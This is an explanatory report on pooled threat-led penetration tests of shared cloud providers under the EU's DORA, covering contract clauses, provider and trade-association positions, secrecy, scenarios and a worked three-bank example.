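The main loss is depth in testing each bank's own setup. FIA and AFME both argued that threat-led tests work best when they concentrate on a few critical functions, and FIA said that, in its experience, a wide scope makes a test more cursory. Both trade associations have an interest in keeping their members' tests small, but they are probably right about this because the number of skilled testers does not grow with the number of banks.

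Unless the lead authority decides otherwise, every member of a pool has to follow every step of an ordinary test, including choosing at least three scenarios. Ten banks testing separately would therefore run at least 30. If they formed a pool, shared one attack on the provider and each kept two aimed at its own functions, they would run 21, or 30% fewer. The pool could reduce the number much further only by cutting the attacks on individual banks, which are the ones that would find a bank's own excessive permissions or unread logs.

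In exchange, at least one scenario in a pooled test must include the provider's own systems, processes and technologies that support the members' critical functions. An individual test does not guarantee this. For a bank that is most uncertain about the provider's side, it may be more useful than a second or third attack on the bank's own staff. AFME also hoped that the banks could share the costs and draw on the provider's technical expertise.

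Banks are also likely to be less candid in a pooled test. They may be competitors, and AFME's participants expected them to be reluctant to let rivals see their weaknesses. The banks would be tempted to agree on a shallow exercise that everyone expects to survive. Lessons drawn for the whole pool could expose one bank's secrets or be too vague to use. FIA added that concerns about competition law would lead firms to withhold information from one another, and that the many confidentiality agreements between them would be hard to manage.

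Keeping a test secret and making quick decisions both get harder with each firm that joins the pool. The Commission wants control teams to be as small as possible, but FIA expected every firm in a pool to want a seat on the team, and feared the team would become too unwieldy to decide quickly. If a defender at the provider notices the testers, for example, somebody has to decide that day whether to explain, pause or carry on.

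FIA and AFME made these predictions in 2024, before DORA applied and with almost no experience of such tests. A small pool of banks that use the same software and have a trusted lead might avoid most of the problems they predicted.

Because a pooled test counts as each member's compulsory test, a bank that tests individually in 2026, joins a pool in 2029 and tests individually again in 2032 goes six years without a full test of the customer side. Its staff and most of its cloud configuration could change completely in that time. Such a bank should budget for a voluntary customer-side test around 2029, even though that test won't count towards its DORA obligations.

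## Getting the cloud provider to take part

Testers may attack the provider only with its permission, which the bank secures mainly through its contract. Article 30(3) of DORA lists the clauses a contract must contain if the service supports a critical or important function. Point (d) obliges the provider to participate and fully cooperate in the bank's threat-led tests. Point (e) gives the bank, its appointed auditors and its supervisors the right to access, inspect and audit the provider. If an audit would affect other clients' rights, it lets the parties agree on another form of assurance, such as an independent auditor's report.

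The allowance for other forms of assurance appears only in the point about audits. On a plain reading, a provider that offers a certificate instead of taking part in a test is therefore relying on a rule about audits. The bank should raise this early, because negotiators easily confuse audits with tests.

### A duty to cooperate, but no duty to pool

Article 30(3) requires the bank to obtain the clauses. The provider must cooperate only because it signed the contract. Google Cloud notes in *EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, an undated page for customers, that DORA's rules on managing providers do not apply directly to the providers.

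DORA also leaves open what full cooperation includes. One provider might let the testers try to deceive its support engineers. Another might think it enough to name a contact person and answer the bank's questions. If the provider does too little, the bank can complain of a breach of contract and may have grounds to terminate. But no bank can move its payment system to another cloud in the few months before a test, and the provider knows that. The bank has only its contract to rely on, whereas supervisors have some powers over providers they have designated as critical.

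A pooled test depends on a further agreement, which neither side has to make. A bank with the standard clause can require the provider to cooperate in the bank's own test, but not to hire a tester for ten banks.

FIA expected even the basic clause to be hard to obtain. It called the right a "carte blanche" that could later conflict with the provider's security policies, because nobody knows the attack scenarios when the parties sign. Each scenario involving the provider would then need its own negotiation and confidentiality agreements. AFME's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards specifying elements related to threat led penetration tests* (2024), the banking lobby's response to the same consultation, contains the same argument in almost the same words.

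The argument is sound, since a contract signed in 2025 cannot describe an attack designed in 2027. But the clause can still be useful, because the contract can set out how the parties will agree on the details, with deadlines and a way to settle disputes.

### What the cloud companies have said

Amazon Web Services (AWS) published a summary of its March 2024 response to the draft testing rules. AWS warned that a badly handled test can harm customers' data, including the data of customers outside the test. It asked for providers to have a larger role, arguing that it knows how to make an attack realistic without endangering that data. It also wanted authorities to share information about weaknesses with each other only on a need-to-know basis. It favoured pooling for tests that involve cloud providers.

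Google has made the clearest commitment. After it was designated a critical provider, it wrote that it "will participate in TLPT by facilitating pooled testing by an external tester". It considers this the best way to test its cloud while managing the risk to other customers.

Google's promise, however, covers only pooled tests, while the duty in Article 30(3) also covers individual tests. Google could therefore offer a large bank on its cloud only a pooled test, which the ECB reserves for exceptional cases. Before choosing the form of test, the bank should ask Google in writing what it would do in an individual test. If Google says it takes part only in pooled tests, the bank can use that answer to argue for an exception.

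Microsoft has committed to less. Its *Primary areas for customer consideration under DORA*, also undated, directs banks to the company's existing penetration-testing programme and to its bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws. Microsoft says there that it will support DORA's testing requirements as far as this is consistent with the safety, security and resilience of its cloud, but it does not mention pooled tests. The existing programme forbids testers to deceive Microsoft's staff or to go further once they have proved a flaw, so it cannot supply an attack on the provider's side, and whether a bank gets one depends on what Microsoft considers safe.

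None of these statements is a refusal. FIA and AFME predicted difficulties before DORA applied, but did not name a provider that had turned a bank down. If a consultant or another bank says that a hyperscaler "doesn't allow" these tests, the control team should treat the claim as unconfirmed and ask the provider for a written answer. A written refusal would also help the bank explain a narrow scope to its supervisor.

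DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for the technology industry, raised the broadest objections. It argued that the testing method does not suit the cloud because the draft rules assumed that a bank manages its own systems. It wanted tests to run only on copies of critical systems and the minimum attack phase to be cut from twelve weeks to four.

The association's response is partly inconsistent. One passage asks the authorities to explicitly encourage pooled tests, while another says the rules should not cover them until TIBER-EU has issued guidance. Several passages match AFME's response almost word for word. The association probably combined contributions from members with different interests, so its demands are poor evidence of what any one cloud company would insist on. Because of the overlap with AFME, similar complaints from DIGITALEUROPE, AFME and FIA should not count as three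 independent judgements.

### What the banks' associations answered

The banks' associations were less keen on pooled tests than AWS and Google were. AFME reported a "high degree of scepticism" about including providers' infrastructure in a bank's test. It thought any test with an outside provider, pooled or not, was highly unlikely to succeed or to finish on time under the draft rules. FIA said other jurisdictions had considered including providers in such tests and decided against it for legal and security reasons, but it did not name the jurisdictions.

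Both associations wanted detailed guidance first. They asked who would own the test, who would pay for damage, and whether the bank directing a pool would be liable if the provider failed to fix what the testers found. AFME also asked that the results of a pooled test remain valid for at least five years, instead of the usual three, because of the effort involved.

Cloud providers are more enthusiastic than banks about pooled testing because it spares providers some tests but leaves banks with the responsibility and the work of coordinating with competitors. Neither side's preference is much evidence of which form of test would find more weaknesses.

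AFME preferred other ways of checking providers, such as security questionnaires. These are cheap, and a bank can send them to hundreds of suppliers. But a questionnaire records only what the provider believes about its own systems, so it probably would not have revealed the Exchange Online flaw behind the 2023 intrusion.

### Harm to other customers and their data

AWS and DIGITALEUROPE argue that a test on the provider's side could harm customers who are not part of it. Neither cites a test that caused such harm, but the argument follows from how shared systems work.

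DIGITALEUROPE goes further and says that nobody can fully remove the risks of testing live systems. That is true, but the providers already accept some of the same risk. A Google Cloud guide for financial customers (2024) describes a yearly multi-day exercise in which Google deliberately breaks parts of its live services. The exercise uses capacity that customers don't need at the time, and Google stops it if engineers cannot find the fix quickly. Google also keeps key experts out to see whether everyone else can cope without them.

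Google's exercises show that a careful provider can run realistic tests on a shared live system, with a limit on the damage and a rule for stopping. They do not prove that an outside team could safely attack Google's identity system, because Google's own staff plan them and they focus more on breakdowns than on intruders.

A restricted scope would answer much of the objection. The provider can create two customer accounts for the test, fill them with invented data, and let the testers try to cross from one to the other. For signing keys, it can plant a decoy key that opens only those accounts. The testers should never need to open a real customer's records. Cloud providers often can't tell what kind of data their customers store, as DIGITALEUROPE itself points out, so the testers can't rely on the provider to warn them which records are sensitive. Too narrow a scope may remove the legal ground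 for a pooled test, but the bank can then use the same precautions in an individual test.

A test run entirely on copies of the provider's systems would not meet the bank's duty under DORA, which requires threat-led tests to run on live production systems. But the testers could show on the live system that they can reach a dangerous control, and then use it only on a copy. The bank would learn whether an intruder could get that far unnoticed, and no other customer would lose service.

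Pooling means the provider runs the risk less often, but it does not make any single attack safer. Suppose, for illustration, that each attack on the provider's side had a 1% chance of disrupting other customers. With 33 individual tests a year, the chance of at least one disruption would be 1 − 0.99³³, or about 28%. With three pooled tests a year, it would be about 3%. The real difference would be smaller, because a pooled test lasts longer and usually covers more services.

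DIGITALEUROPE also proposed that a control team suspend an individual test if it endangered the provider's services, and consider continuing it as a pooled test. Suspending the test is sensible, but switching to a pooled one would hardly ever work. The bank would have to find partners, the authorities would have to agree on a lead firm, and the provider would have to hire a tester, while the first team of attackers waited.

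The association's proposed limit on leg-ups would do more damage to the test. It wanted the control team to give testers no access to the provider's systems beyond what the bank ordinarily has. The testers would then have to break into a hyperscaler from outside before examining anything inside it, and might not succeed in the twelve weeks available. If they failed, the bank would learn that the outer defences had held, but not what an intruder with one engineer's stolen login could reach. A better limit would allow a leg-up into the provider's systems but confine its use to the accounts created for the test.

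### Findings that could endanger everyone

The providers' strongest objection concerns what happens to the results. A report that explains how to forge login tokens for thousands of organisations would be very valuable to an attacker until the provider fixed the flaw. AWS wanted secure channels and a scheme for classifying such information by sensitivity. AFME suggested a classified system for exchanging it.

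Pooling produces fewer sensitive reports because there are fewer tests, but more people see each report. If ten banks pool a test and each has four people on its control team, 40 bank employees will know about the secret test, in addition to people at the provider, the testers and the authorities.

The parties can prepare separate documents for the provider's engineers and the banks. The engineers need every technical detail. The banks need to know which targets the testers reached, how long the testers went unnoticed, what each bank must change in its own settings, and when the provider will finish its repairs. If a bank's experts need to check the evidence, they can read it at the provider's offices without taking a copy.

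The provider needs the findings quickly, even from an individual test that it did not organise. DIGITALEUROPE wanted testers to report any flaw in a provider's service immediately, because other customers might be exposed to it. Immediate reporting is right for a flaw that a real attacker could already be using. For a lesser weakness, the control team might let the attack run for a few more days before reporting it, since an immediate repair would reveal the test to the provider's defenders. The contract should specify which flaws must be reported immediately and which can wait.

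A provider has good reasons to withhold the steps of an attack, but withholding whether the attack succeeded takes confidentiality too far. The bank remains responsible for the risk and needs the result to judge whether to keep its payments with the provider.

### Duplicate tests

DIGITALEUROPE feared that financial firms across the EU would overload a single provider with tests. It gave no estimate, and said that providers could not predict how many customers would ask. If only one bank in five includes the provider in its test, the load is probably manageable. DORA has now applied for almost two years, so the large providers must know roughly how many requests they receive. A provider that says it is overloaded should be able to tell the bank how many tests it has hosted and how many it has declined.

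The association suggested letting providers reuse evidence. An independent assessor would test the provider once, and every customer could rely on the result. This makes good sense for the systems that all customers share. For example, a provider's protection of its signing keys is the same for every bank, so one thorough test could inform all of them until those systems change substantially.

Reused evidence does not cover the bank's own settings or replace its compulsory test. It is most useful for narrowing a request. A bank that has read a recent, detailed report on the provider's identity system can ask for a simulated attack on the provider's support staff instead.

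### False alarms and secrecy

The test is partly meant to find out how the provider's defenders react to an alarm. But the defenders could spend so much time on the testers that they miss a real intruder.

A small group at the provider can reduce this danger. Its members know when the testers are working and from which addresses, so they can check within minutes whether an alarm came from the test. They should keep quiet about the test unless the defenders are about to harm a customer.

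A cloud provider that knows about a test can also inadvertently reveal it, as AFME explained from its members' experience. Testing companies often send phishing emails from a public cloud, and they register this activity with the provider so that it won't be shut down. When the bank's defenders notice the emails and ask the provider to act, it does nothing because it knows the emails are part of a test. The defenders conclude that they are watching an exercise and may stop behaving as they would in a real attack.

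AFME wanted control teams to be free to respond immediately, for example by stopping the defenders' usual contact with the cloud company. This would keep the test secret, but it would cut the defenders off from the company if a real attack began. It would be better for the cloud company to treat the defenders' complaint as genuine and suspend the testers' account. The testers would lose some equipment, as real attackers would, and continue from a spare account.

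### Whether the testers are good enough

The draft rules required the staff of testing companies to have at least five years' experience. AFME and DIGITALEUROPE considered the number arbitrary and feared it would further limit an already scarce service. AFME preferred accreditation and pointed to the UK, where the Bank of England worked with CREST, an accreditation body for security testers, on standards for CBEST.

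Testers' experience with shared clouds matters more here than their general experience. In March 2024, FIA and AFME both said that the market had too little experience of shared or pooled tests, and that a bank was unlikely to find anyone with the required knowledge. The market may have grown since, but the concern remains reasonable. Someone who has spent years breaking into banks' office networks may know little about a hyperscaler's control plane, and the people who know it best often work for the provider.

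The provider has good reason to want skilled, trustworthy testers, but in a pooled test the provider hires them, so the banks also have to guard against a team that does not try very hard. FIA noted that nobody had settled what happens if the bank and the provider disagree about the testers. One workable arrangement is for the provider to propose three qualified companies and the bank directing the test to choose among them. The threat intelligence should come from a company that does not depend on the provider for work, because a provider that helps write the scenarios could steer them away from its weak points.

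### What providers offer instead of a test

Large providers already undergo many audits. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) reports that an unnamed major cloud provider found its designation as a critical provider more a gradual change than an abrupt one, because it had spent several years preparing for DORA. The provider also said that extensive audits before DORA had supported the security of its infrastructure. Google Cloud lists SOC 2 reports, certification under ISO 27001 and Germany's C5 scheme among the evidence it gives customers.

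AWS has argued that banks should be able to rely on outside certificates. The ECB's draft guide to cloud outsourcing had said that banks should test their providers' recovery plans and not rely exclusively on certificates. In its comments of July 2024, AWS replied that tests for individual customers could endanger the shared environment, for example if a bank asked it to shut down a data centre. AWS also pointed out that DORA lets the authority overseeing a critical provider rely on outside certificates, and concluded that banks should be able to rely on the same ones.

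The objection to shutting down a data centre for one customer is sound. The second argument is weaker, because an overseer that may take certificates into account can also ask questions and inspect the provider. Both arguments concern recovery from breakdowns, and AWS did not offer them as reasons to avoid threat-led tests.

The main substitutes differ in who chooses what to examine and in whether anyone attacks anything.

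| Evidence | Who picks the scope | Does anyone attack live systems? | What the bank sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | The provider, within the auditing profession's criteria | No; auditors check whether controls worked over several months | The full report, in confidence |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The provider | No; auditors check how the provider manages security | The certificate, and sometimes a list of controls |
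| C5 report | The provider picks the services; Germany's cybersecurity agency sets the criteria | Only in the provider's yearly penetration tests, which the auditor checks on paper | The auditor's report |
| FedRAMP red-team exercise | The provider, within US government rules | Usually | Little, as the results are for US agencies |
| The provider's own red team | The provider | Yes | Whatever the provider agrees to share |
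| Pooled audit by banks | The banks, in negotiation with the provider | No | The audit findings |

A SOC 2 Type II report describes the provider's controls, explains how the auditor checked each one, and lists the exceptions. It can show a bank whether the provider reviews its administrators' access every quarter, but not whether an intruder could get around that review. The bank should first check that the report covers the services and regions it uses, because the provider chooses what to include.

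An ISO 27001 certificate reveals less. It confirms that the provider has a working system for managing security risks, but gives very little detail about how well any particular defence works.

C5 comes closer to a test because the 2020 edition of its criteria requires the provider to arrange penetration tests at least once a year, by its own qualified staff or by outsiders. A bank that receives a C5 report can therefore expect a recent penetration test to exist and ask for a summary of it. However, these tests need not be covert and may cover only one system at a time.

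FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, requires red-team exercises for services at its moderate and high security levels under the rules based on the fifth revision of the federal security controls. Of the outside schemes in the table, FedRAMP comes closest to threat-led testing. A European bank can rarely see the results, and the approval may not cover the European regions where the bank's data is stored. The requirement is still useful in negotiation, because a provider that hosts red-team exercises for the US government can't easily claim that they are impossible in a shared cloud.

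For most hyperscalers, the most skilled friendly attacker they face is probably their own red team. It knows the systems, works all year and can attack things that no outsider would be allowed to touch. But its members work for the company they are attacking, and customers usually hear little about what they find. Google says that financial firms may ask to review the results of its resilience tests. A bank could ask every provider for similar information about its red team's exercises, such as how many it ran in the past year, which systems they covered and how long the defenders took to notice.

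In a pooled audit, several banks send auditors to the provider together and share the work. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, an association of European financial firms, organises such audits. The banks have more say over the scope than with any certificate, and can interview staff and inspect evidence that a written report would only summarise. A pooled audit does not involve attacking systems, but it would be a good way to check the age of signing keys or whether the provider has fixed the weaknesses an earlier test found.

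The Commission's rules on contracts for critical functions allow banks to use certificates and providers' audit reports, but not to rely on them alone over time. A bank that cannot get a live test should combine several kinds of evidence. For the payment system, the best combination is probably a current SOC 2 or C5 report, a summary of the provider's own red-team results on its identity system, and a pooled audit to check both. The bank would learn a good deal about the provider's controls from these, but no outsider would have tried to defeat them.

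### Whether anyone has run a pooled test

It is unclear whether any hyperscaler had completed a pooled threat-led test by December 2026. Google says it will take part but does not mention a completed test, and the papers from AWS and Microsoft do not report one either. This is only weak evidence that none had taken place, since the parties keep such tests secret while they run and have little reason to publicise them afterwards.

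The nearest known case is still Murex's pooled test of MX.3, the trading platform it hosts for clients. According to AFME, Murex's Jean Al Zreibi described some advantages of pooled testing at the April 2024 workshop, along with some points that DORA left uncertain. In its account, AFME does not say how many banks took part in the test, who carried out the attack, what the testers found or whether a supervisor followed the test.

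Murex's experience applies only partly to a hyperscaler, which sells hundreds of services to all kinds of customers. The workshop's participants thought the provider might be best placed to find common ground between the banks. This is plausible for Murex, whose clients all use one product, but less so for a hyperscaler, which may not know what each bank runs on its machines.

FIA wrote a month before the workshop that "significant uncertainty" surrounded the attempts providers had made so far. A bank that joins a pooled test of a hyperscaler should therefore assume it is among the first. It should ask the provider whether it has hosted a pooled test before and, if so, whether the bank can speak in confidence to another bank that took part.

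### Clauses to secure in the contract

A bank that asks for special terms will probably meet resistance. In its comments to the ECB, AWS argued that individually negotiated clauses are costly and unnecessary for services that work the same way for every customer. That is a reasonable argument about standard services, but a threat-led test is not one. The bank can leave the main contract unchanged and put the terms of the test in a separate agreement. It should start from the provider's existing DORA terms. Google, for example, offers such terms on request.

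These are the points to secure, roughly in order of importance.

1. The provider will take part in individual and joint tests as well as pooled ones. Otherwise a provider that prefers pools can decline the form of test that the supervisor has chosen.
2. The provider will answer a request about scope within a fixed time, for example 30 days. If it rejects an attack, it must give a reason and propose a safer version.
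3. Named employees of the provider will join the control team, and they will not warn the provider's defenders.
4. The provider will supply agreed leg-ups, such as an engineer's login that works only on the accounts created for the test.
5. The bank can reject a tester, and the parties have a quick way to settle disagreements about the choice.
6. Either side can stop the attack to prevent serious harm. The agreement should say what counts as serious, who decides, and how the test resumes.
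7. The bank will receive a minimum set of findings by a fixed date, together with the provider's timetable for repairs and a way to check that it has made them.
8. The parties have agreed who pays for damage, including damage to the provider's other customers, and whose insurance covers it.

AFME suggested recording the risks, the scope and each party's responsibilities in a commitment letter. This is a good way to handle points that nobody could have foreseen when the contract was signed, because the parties can change the letter for each test without amending the contract.

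If a bank uses a hyperscaler through a software vendor, it has no direct contract with the hyperscaler, so it should check that the vendor has obtained matching rights. Google Cloud offers such vendors terms equivalent to those it gives financial firms, so a vendor on Google's cloud has little reason not to have these rights.

The bank should also keep a dated copy of whatever it signs. In its draft guide, the ECB wanted providers to sign a separate copy of terms they store online, to prevent unilateral changes. AWS objected that this would not work for services that change constantly. A separate agreement for the test avoids the dispute, because its terms need to stay fixed for only a year or so.

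### Signs that cooperation is only nominal

A provider can meet every deadline and still host a test that could not have found anything. Some warning signs appear before the attack starts. The provider may offer only the access that any customer could buy, exclude its employees from the scope without explanation, or insist on a tester that gets most of its income from the provider. It may also respond to each proposed attack by presenting another certificate.

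Other signs during the attack are that the provider pauses the test whenever the testers make progress, or that its defenders react so quickly and precisely that somebody has probably warned them. At the end, the bank receives a statement that the testers found no critical weaknesses, with no list of what they tried or when the defenders noticed them.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. Skilled defenders sometimes catch testers within an hour, and a pause may have prevented an outage. The control team should ask for the reason at the time and write down the answer.

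Before the team lead signs the scope document, the team can ask the provider which test results would lead it to change its own systems or procedures. A provider that takes the test seriously should be able to name several, such as a support engineer resetting a password without checking the caller's identity, or a forged token setting off no alarm. If it cannot name any, the bank should tell its directors and its supervisor that the exercise tests only the bank's side, and look for other evidence about the provider.

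## Running a pooled test from notification to attestation

A pooled test goes through the same stages as an individual one, but several banks and supervisors have to act together at each stage. The European Commission's final rules, published on 18 June 2025, govern how they do this. AFME, FIA and DIGITALEUROPE objected to a 2024 draft, and some details have changed since. For instance, the final text requires only the testing team's manager to have five years' experience, while the other testers need two.

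Suppose three banks want to test the hyperscaler they share. The first is a large German bank that the ECB supervises directly. The second is a smaller Maltese bank under national supervision, and the third is a Swedish bank, outside the euro area. All three run customer payments and online banking on the same hosted database and login service.

### Forming the pool

The German bank tells the ECB that it plans to run a pooled test. The ECB contacts the Maltese and Swedish authorities, and together they assess whether the test is feasible and suitable for each bank. The Maltese authority is the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), which oversees these tests for the firms it licenses, except for large banks under the ECB, according to its *TIBER-MT and DORA TLPT-MT National Implementation Document* (2025). In this example, the ECB has agreed to make one of its rare exceptions for a pooled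 test.

The authorities then choose the designated financial entity, the bank that will direct the test. They must consider which services each bank buys from the hyperscaler and what would make the test efficient. Here they choose the German bank, which buys the widest range of services. The ECB therefore leads the test unless the three authorities agree otherwise. The other two authorities can observe or assign a test manager of their own.

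From then on, the lead authority acts for the other two at every stage. The Maltese bank receives its notification, approvals and attestation from the ECB. A pool of three large euro-area banks would be easier to organise, because the ECB would be the only authority from the start.

The rules set no deadline for forming a pool. Each bank's deadlines start when it receives its notification, so the banks should ask the ECB to notify all three on the same day. Otherwise they will have different deadlines for the same test. They should also have the hyperscaler's written agreement and a shortlist of testers by the day of notification. The ECB's framework allows banks to start looking for testers before the notification arrives.

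### The calendar

| Stage | Time allowed or expected | Kind of figure | Three-bank example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification to scope document | 26 weeks | Maximum (six months) | 26 weeks |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 weeks | Typical | 6 weeks |
| Attack plan | 2 to 3 weeks | Typical, from the ECB's framework | 3 weeks |
| Active attack | 12 weeks | Minimum | 16 weeks |
| Reports, replay and joint exercise | 10 weeks | Maximum | 10 weeks |
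| Summary and repair plan | 8 weeks | Maximum | 8 weeks |
| Authorities' approvals | No figure | None | 4 weeks |
| Total | About 60 weeks before the attack plan and approvals | Mixed | 73 weeks |

A test can take less or more than 60 weeks, because banks can finish the scope early and the attack can last much longer than 12 weeks. The figures in the last column are assumptions that allow extra weeks for the intelligence and the attack because three banks take part. At 73 weeks, the pooled test takes up almost half of the three-year cycle.

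The approvals are the hardest part to predict because the lead authority has no deadline for any of them. It must approve the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, each before the next stage can begin. After the attack, it must confirm that the testers' and defenders' reports are complete before the last eight weeks can start.

The first 26 weeks also leave less time than they appear to. Each bank has three months to submit its project plan, contact details and code name, and sets up its full control team only after the authority has accepted them. The team may then have three months or less to write the scope document and get it approved by the bank's management body. If one bank's approval is late, the other two have to wait, so the pool should set its own deadline at about week 20.

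The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) estimates the control team's weekly hours for a test. Over all the stages, these add up to about 410 to 950 hours for the team's lead and 250 to 530 for each other member. The German bank's lead will probably need more, because the estimate does not include time for coordinating two other banks.

### Who signs with whom

The hyperscaler hires the testers, as in any pooled test. The banks hire the threat intelligence company, because the European Commission's rules define it as one hired by the financial firm. Under the ECB's framework, all the parties must use the same testers and intelligence company. The simplest arrangement is probably for the German bank to sign with the intelligence company and the other two to co-sign.

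The testers also need permission from each bank, because the hyperscaler cannot consent to an attack on a bank's administrators. This permission should be in writing and cover the bank's own systems and staff. Under the ECB's framework, all the participating firms should agree with both companies on confidentiality, liability, the destruction of data and forbidden methods.

| Party | Signs with | Who knows of the test | Power to stop the attack |
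|---|---|---|---|
| German bank (designated) | Intelligence company, hyperscaler, testers (authorisation) | Its control team and management body | Its control team lead can suspend the test |
| Maltese and Swedish banks | The same | Their control teams and management bodies | The rules don't say whether their leads can stop the whole test |
| Hyperscaler | Testers, each bank | A few employees on the control teams | None in the rules, so it needs a contract clause |
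| Testers | Hyperscaler, each bank (authorisation) | The assigned team | None in the rules, but they must keep within the agreed scope |
| Intelligence company | The banks | The assigned team | None |
| ECB (lead authority) | Nobody | Test manager and alternate | It can refuse approvals or withhold the attestation |

### When the provider pays its own attacker

In a pooled test, the hyperscaler pays the company that attacks it, and the customers it wants to keep will read the results. A testing company that hopes for more work from the hyperscaler has a reason to go easy on it. The problem is milder in an individual test, because the bank that pays the testers also suffers if they miss something. In a pool, the banks bear much of that risk, although the hyperscaler pays the testers.

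The European Commission's rules make the control teams responsible for choosing the testers, even if the hyperscaler signs the contract. The control teams must check the candidates' experience, references and insurance, and send the evidence to the authority before anyone signs. If the authority finds that a company does not qualify, the control team may not hire it. In a pool, however, the hyperscaler hires the testers, and this rule does not mention the hyperscaler. The pool agreement should therefore forbid the hyperscaler to sign until the ECB has seen the evidence and raised no objection.

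The rules on independence are stricter for the intelligence company than for the testers. Its staff may not do defensive work for the banks or the hyperscaler during the test, or any other work that could create a conflict of interest. The matching rule for testers bars only ties to an intelligence company that does such defensive work.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) fills part of this gap. It excludes a testing company that has sold technology or security services to the bank or its provider, if those services create a conflict. The test manager can object unless the evidence shows conclusively that there is no conflict. The guidance also strongly recommends changing testing companies for every test. But it covers conflicts from other work, past or present, and not from the fee for the test itself or the hope of future contracts.

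The weekly reports that testers must send to the control teams and test managers may reveal that the testers are holding back. The attack on the hyperscaler may start late or stop at the first obstacle, while the attacks on the banks continue energetically. The testers may also never ask for the planned leg-ups.

The pool agreement can reduce the temptation further, although no rule requires these terms:

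- The hyperscaler pays a fixed fee when the testers deliver their report, whatever they found.
- The testers send every draft to the German bank and the hyperscaler at the same time.
- The testing company accepts no other work from the hyperscaler for two years after the test.
- The German bank can have the company replaced.

The two-year ban may be hard to obtain, because few testing companies know hyperscalers well and those that do will not want to lose a large client. If the hyperscaler or the testers refuse, the banks should at least ask how much of the testing company's income comes from the hyperscaler. None of these terms guarantees a determined attack. The weekly reports are probably the best protection, if someone on the German bank's control team knows enough about cloud attacks to see when the testers have given up too early.

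### Keeping the secret in four organisations

Each bank has its own control team. Under the rules, the hyperscaler does not have a separate one, so its staff join the banks' teams. The ECB's guidance suggests a small number of people from the provider, with one main contact, and encourages the provider to include a senior executive. In this example, each bank has four people on its team, and the same three hyperscaler employees work with every team.

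The rules require at least three testers, two intelligence specialists, and a test manager with an alternate, which brings the total from 15 people to 22. The management bodies also have to approve the scope, so three boards of ten would add 30. More than half of the people who know about the test would then be directors. They don't need to know the dates or methods, so the board papers can leave these out.

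The European Commission's rules limit knowledge of the test to the control team, the management body, the testers, the intelligence company and the authority. Any hyperscaler employee who knows about the test, including whoever arranges the testers' contract, should therefore formally belong to a control team. The ECB's guidance allows lawyers and buyers to help occasionally without joining the day-to-day team, and suggests that they sign a confidentiality agreement.

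The defenders at all four organisations must not know about the test. They include the banks' help desks and security staff, the hyperscaler's security team, and the support engineers whom the testers will try to deceive. The hyperscaler's account managers for the three banks should not know either, because they talk to the banks' technical staff every week.

Pooling also creates a new way for news of the test to leak. The hyperscaler has to issue a purchase order to a well-known testing company, and its own security staff may be able to see the order. The legal department can place it under a code name. The rules require secrecy arrangements for the provider's staff and code names where possible, but do not mention purchase orders. Each bank submits its own code name, so a leaked name may show where the leak began.

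The control teams may notice a leak when defenders tighten the monitoring of an account just before the testers reach it, or ask questions about a system that nobody has attacked yet. The hyperscaler's three employees can compare the defenders' behaviour with how they behaved in the months before the test. A control team that suspects a leak should tell the test manager immediately, as set out in the European Central Bank's guide.

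One bank's mistake could harm the others. Under the ECB's guidance, the authority may withhold the attestation if a bank improperly tells its defenders about the test. The rules do not specify whether a leak at the Maltese bank would cause the German and Swedish banks to lose theirs. The pool should ask the ECB before the test starts and record the answer.

### Three scenarios and four risk assessments

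The intelligence company proposes scenarios, and each bank's control team lead must select at least three. Together, the selected scenarios must threaten the confidentiality of data, its integrity (whether it is correct) and the availability of a service. The three banks choose the following, starting with the attack on the provider's own systems that every pool must include.

1. A state-backed group deceives one of the hyperscaler's support engineers and works its way to the identity system. It uses a decoy signing key to forge tokens for three accounts, one created for each bank, and reads invented online-banking records there.
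2. A criminal group steals the login of a bank's administrator and changes the amount of a payment that the control team has planted.
3. An extortion group breaks into a software developer's laptop and gains the power to delete the payment database and its backups. The testers demonstrate this on a spare database, because the rules forbid them to interrupt a critical function intentionally.

The testers carry out the first scenario once, against the hyperscaler, and the other two at each of the three banks, for a total of seven attacks. The first scenario passes through live systems that serve hospitals and shops as well as banks, which is the legal basis for pooling the test. The lead authority should confirm in writing that this shared attack counts as one of each bank's three scenarios, because this is not explicit in the rules.

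The lead authority can also excuse the banks from repeating steps. It might accept one intelligence report with a separate annex for each bank, or one launch meeting instead of three. Dropping the second or third scenario at one of the banks would be less sensible, because that bank would then have no result for its own side.

Each bank makes its own risk assessment, and the German bank makes a fourth, covering the risks of testing several firms together. The ECB's framework mentions a shared provider as a possible single point of failure. If the first scenario disrupted the identity system, payments could stop at all three banks at once, but each bank might treat that as a local problem in its own assessment. The German bank could therefore rule out attacks on the identity system on days when the banks expect unusually heavy payment traffic.

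The rules also require the control teams to consider the effect on third parties. The hyperscaler's three employees have to supply this part of the assessment, because the banks do not know who its other customers are or what they run. The employees might require the testers to stay in one region, or to try each step on an isolated copy first. The rules leave these details to the parties.

### When the provider's defenders raise the alarm

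Suppose that in the ninth week of the attack, the hyperscaler's security team discovers a forged token. The team cannot tell whether the token came from testers or criminals, and prepares to cancel every token in the region, which would log out thousands of customers.

The control team must arrange to be told of any detection, including one by the provider's staff, and must contain the response where necessary. Under the ECB's guidance, the team should step in only if the response would damage the business or bring in outsiders such as the police. A region-wide logout would justify stepping in.

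Before the hyperscaler's three employees can step in, they have to find out whose token it is. The testers' weekly reports are too slow for this. Under the ECB's framework, testers should log all their actions, and the framework strongly recommends daily meetings with the control team and test manager. No rule gives the three employees live access to the log, but they need to be able to read it at any hour, or they would have to guess whose token it is. If an entry matches the token, one of them can limit the response without explaining why. If none does, they should treat the intrusion as real and have the test suspended.

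The arrangement is not working if an alarm goes unexplained for more than an hour, or if two control teams give different answers about it. Both can easily happen in a pool, because the same forged token may set off alarms at the hyperscaler and at a bank. So one of the hyperscaler's three employees should always be on call, and the banks' leads should treat that person's answer as final until the next joint call.

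The European Commission's rules allow the control team lead to suspend the test in exceptional circumstances, such as danger to data or disruption of the provider's services. A pool has three leads, and the rules do not specify which one has this power. They also give the provider no power of its own to stop an attack on its systems.

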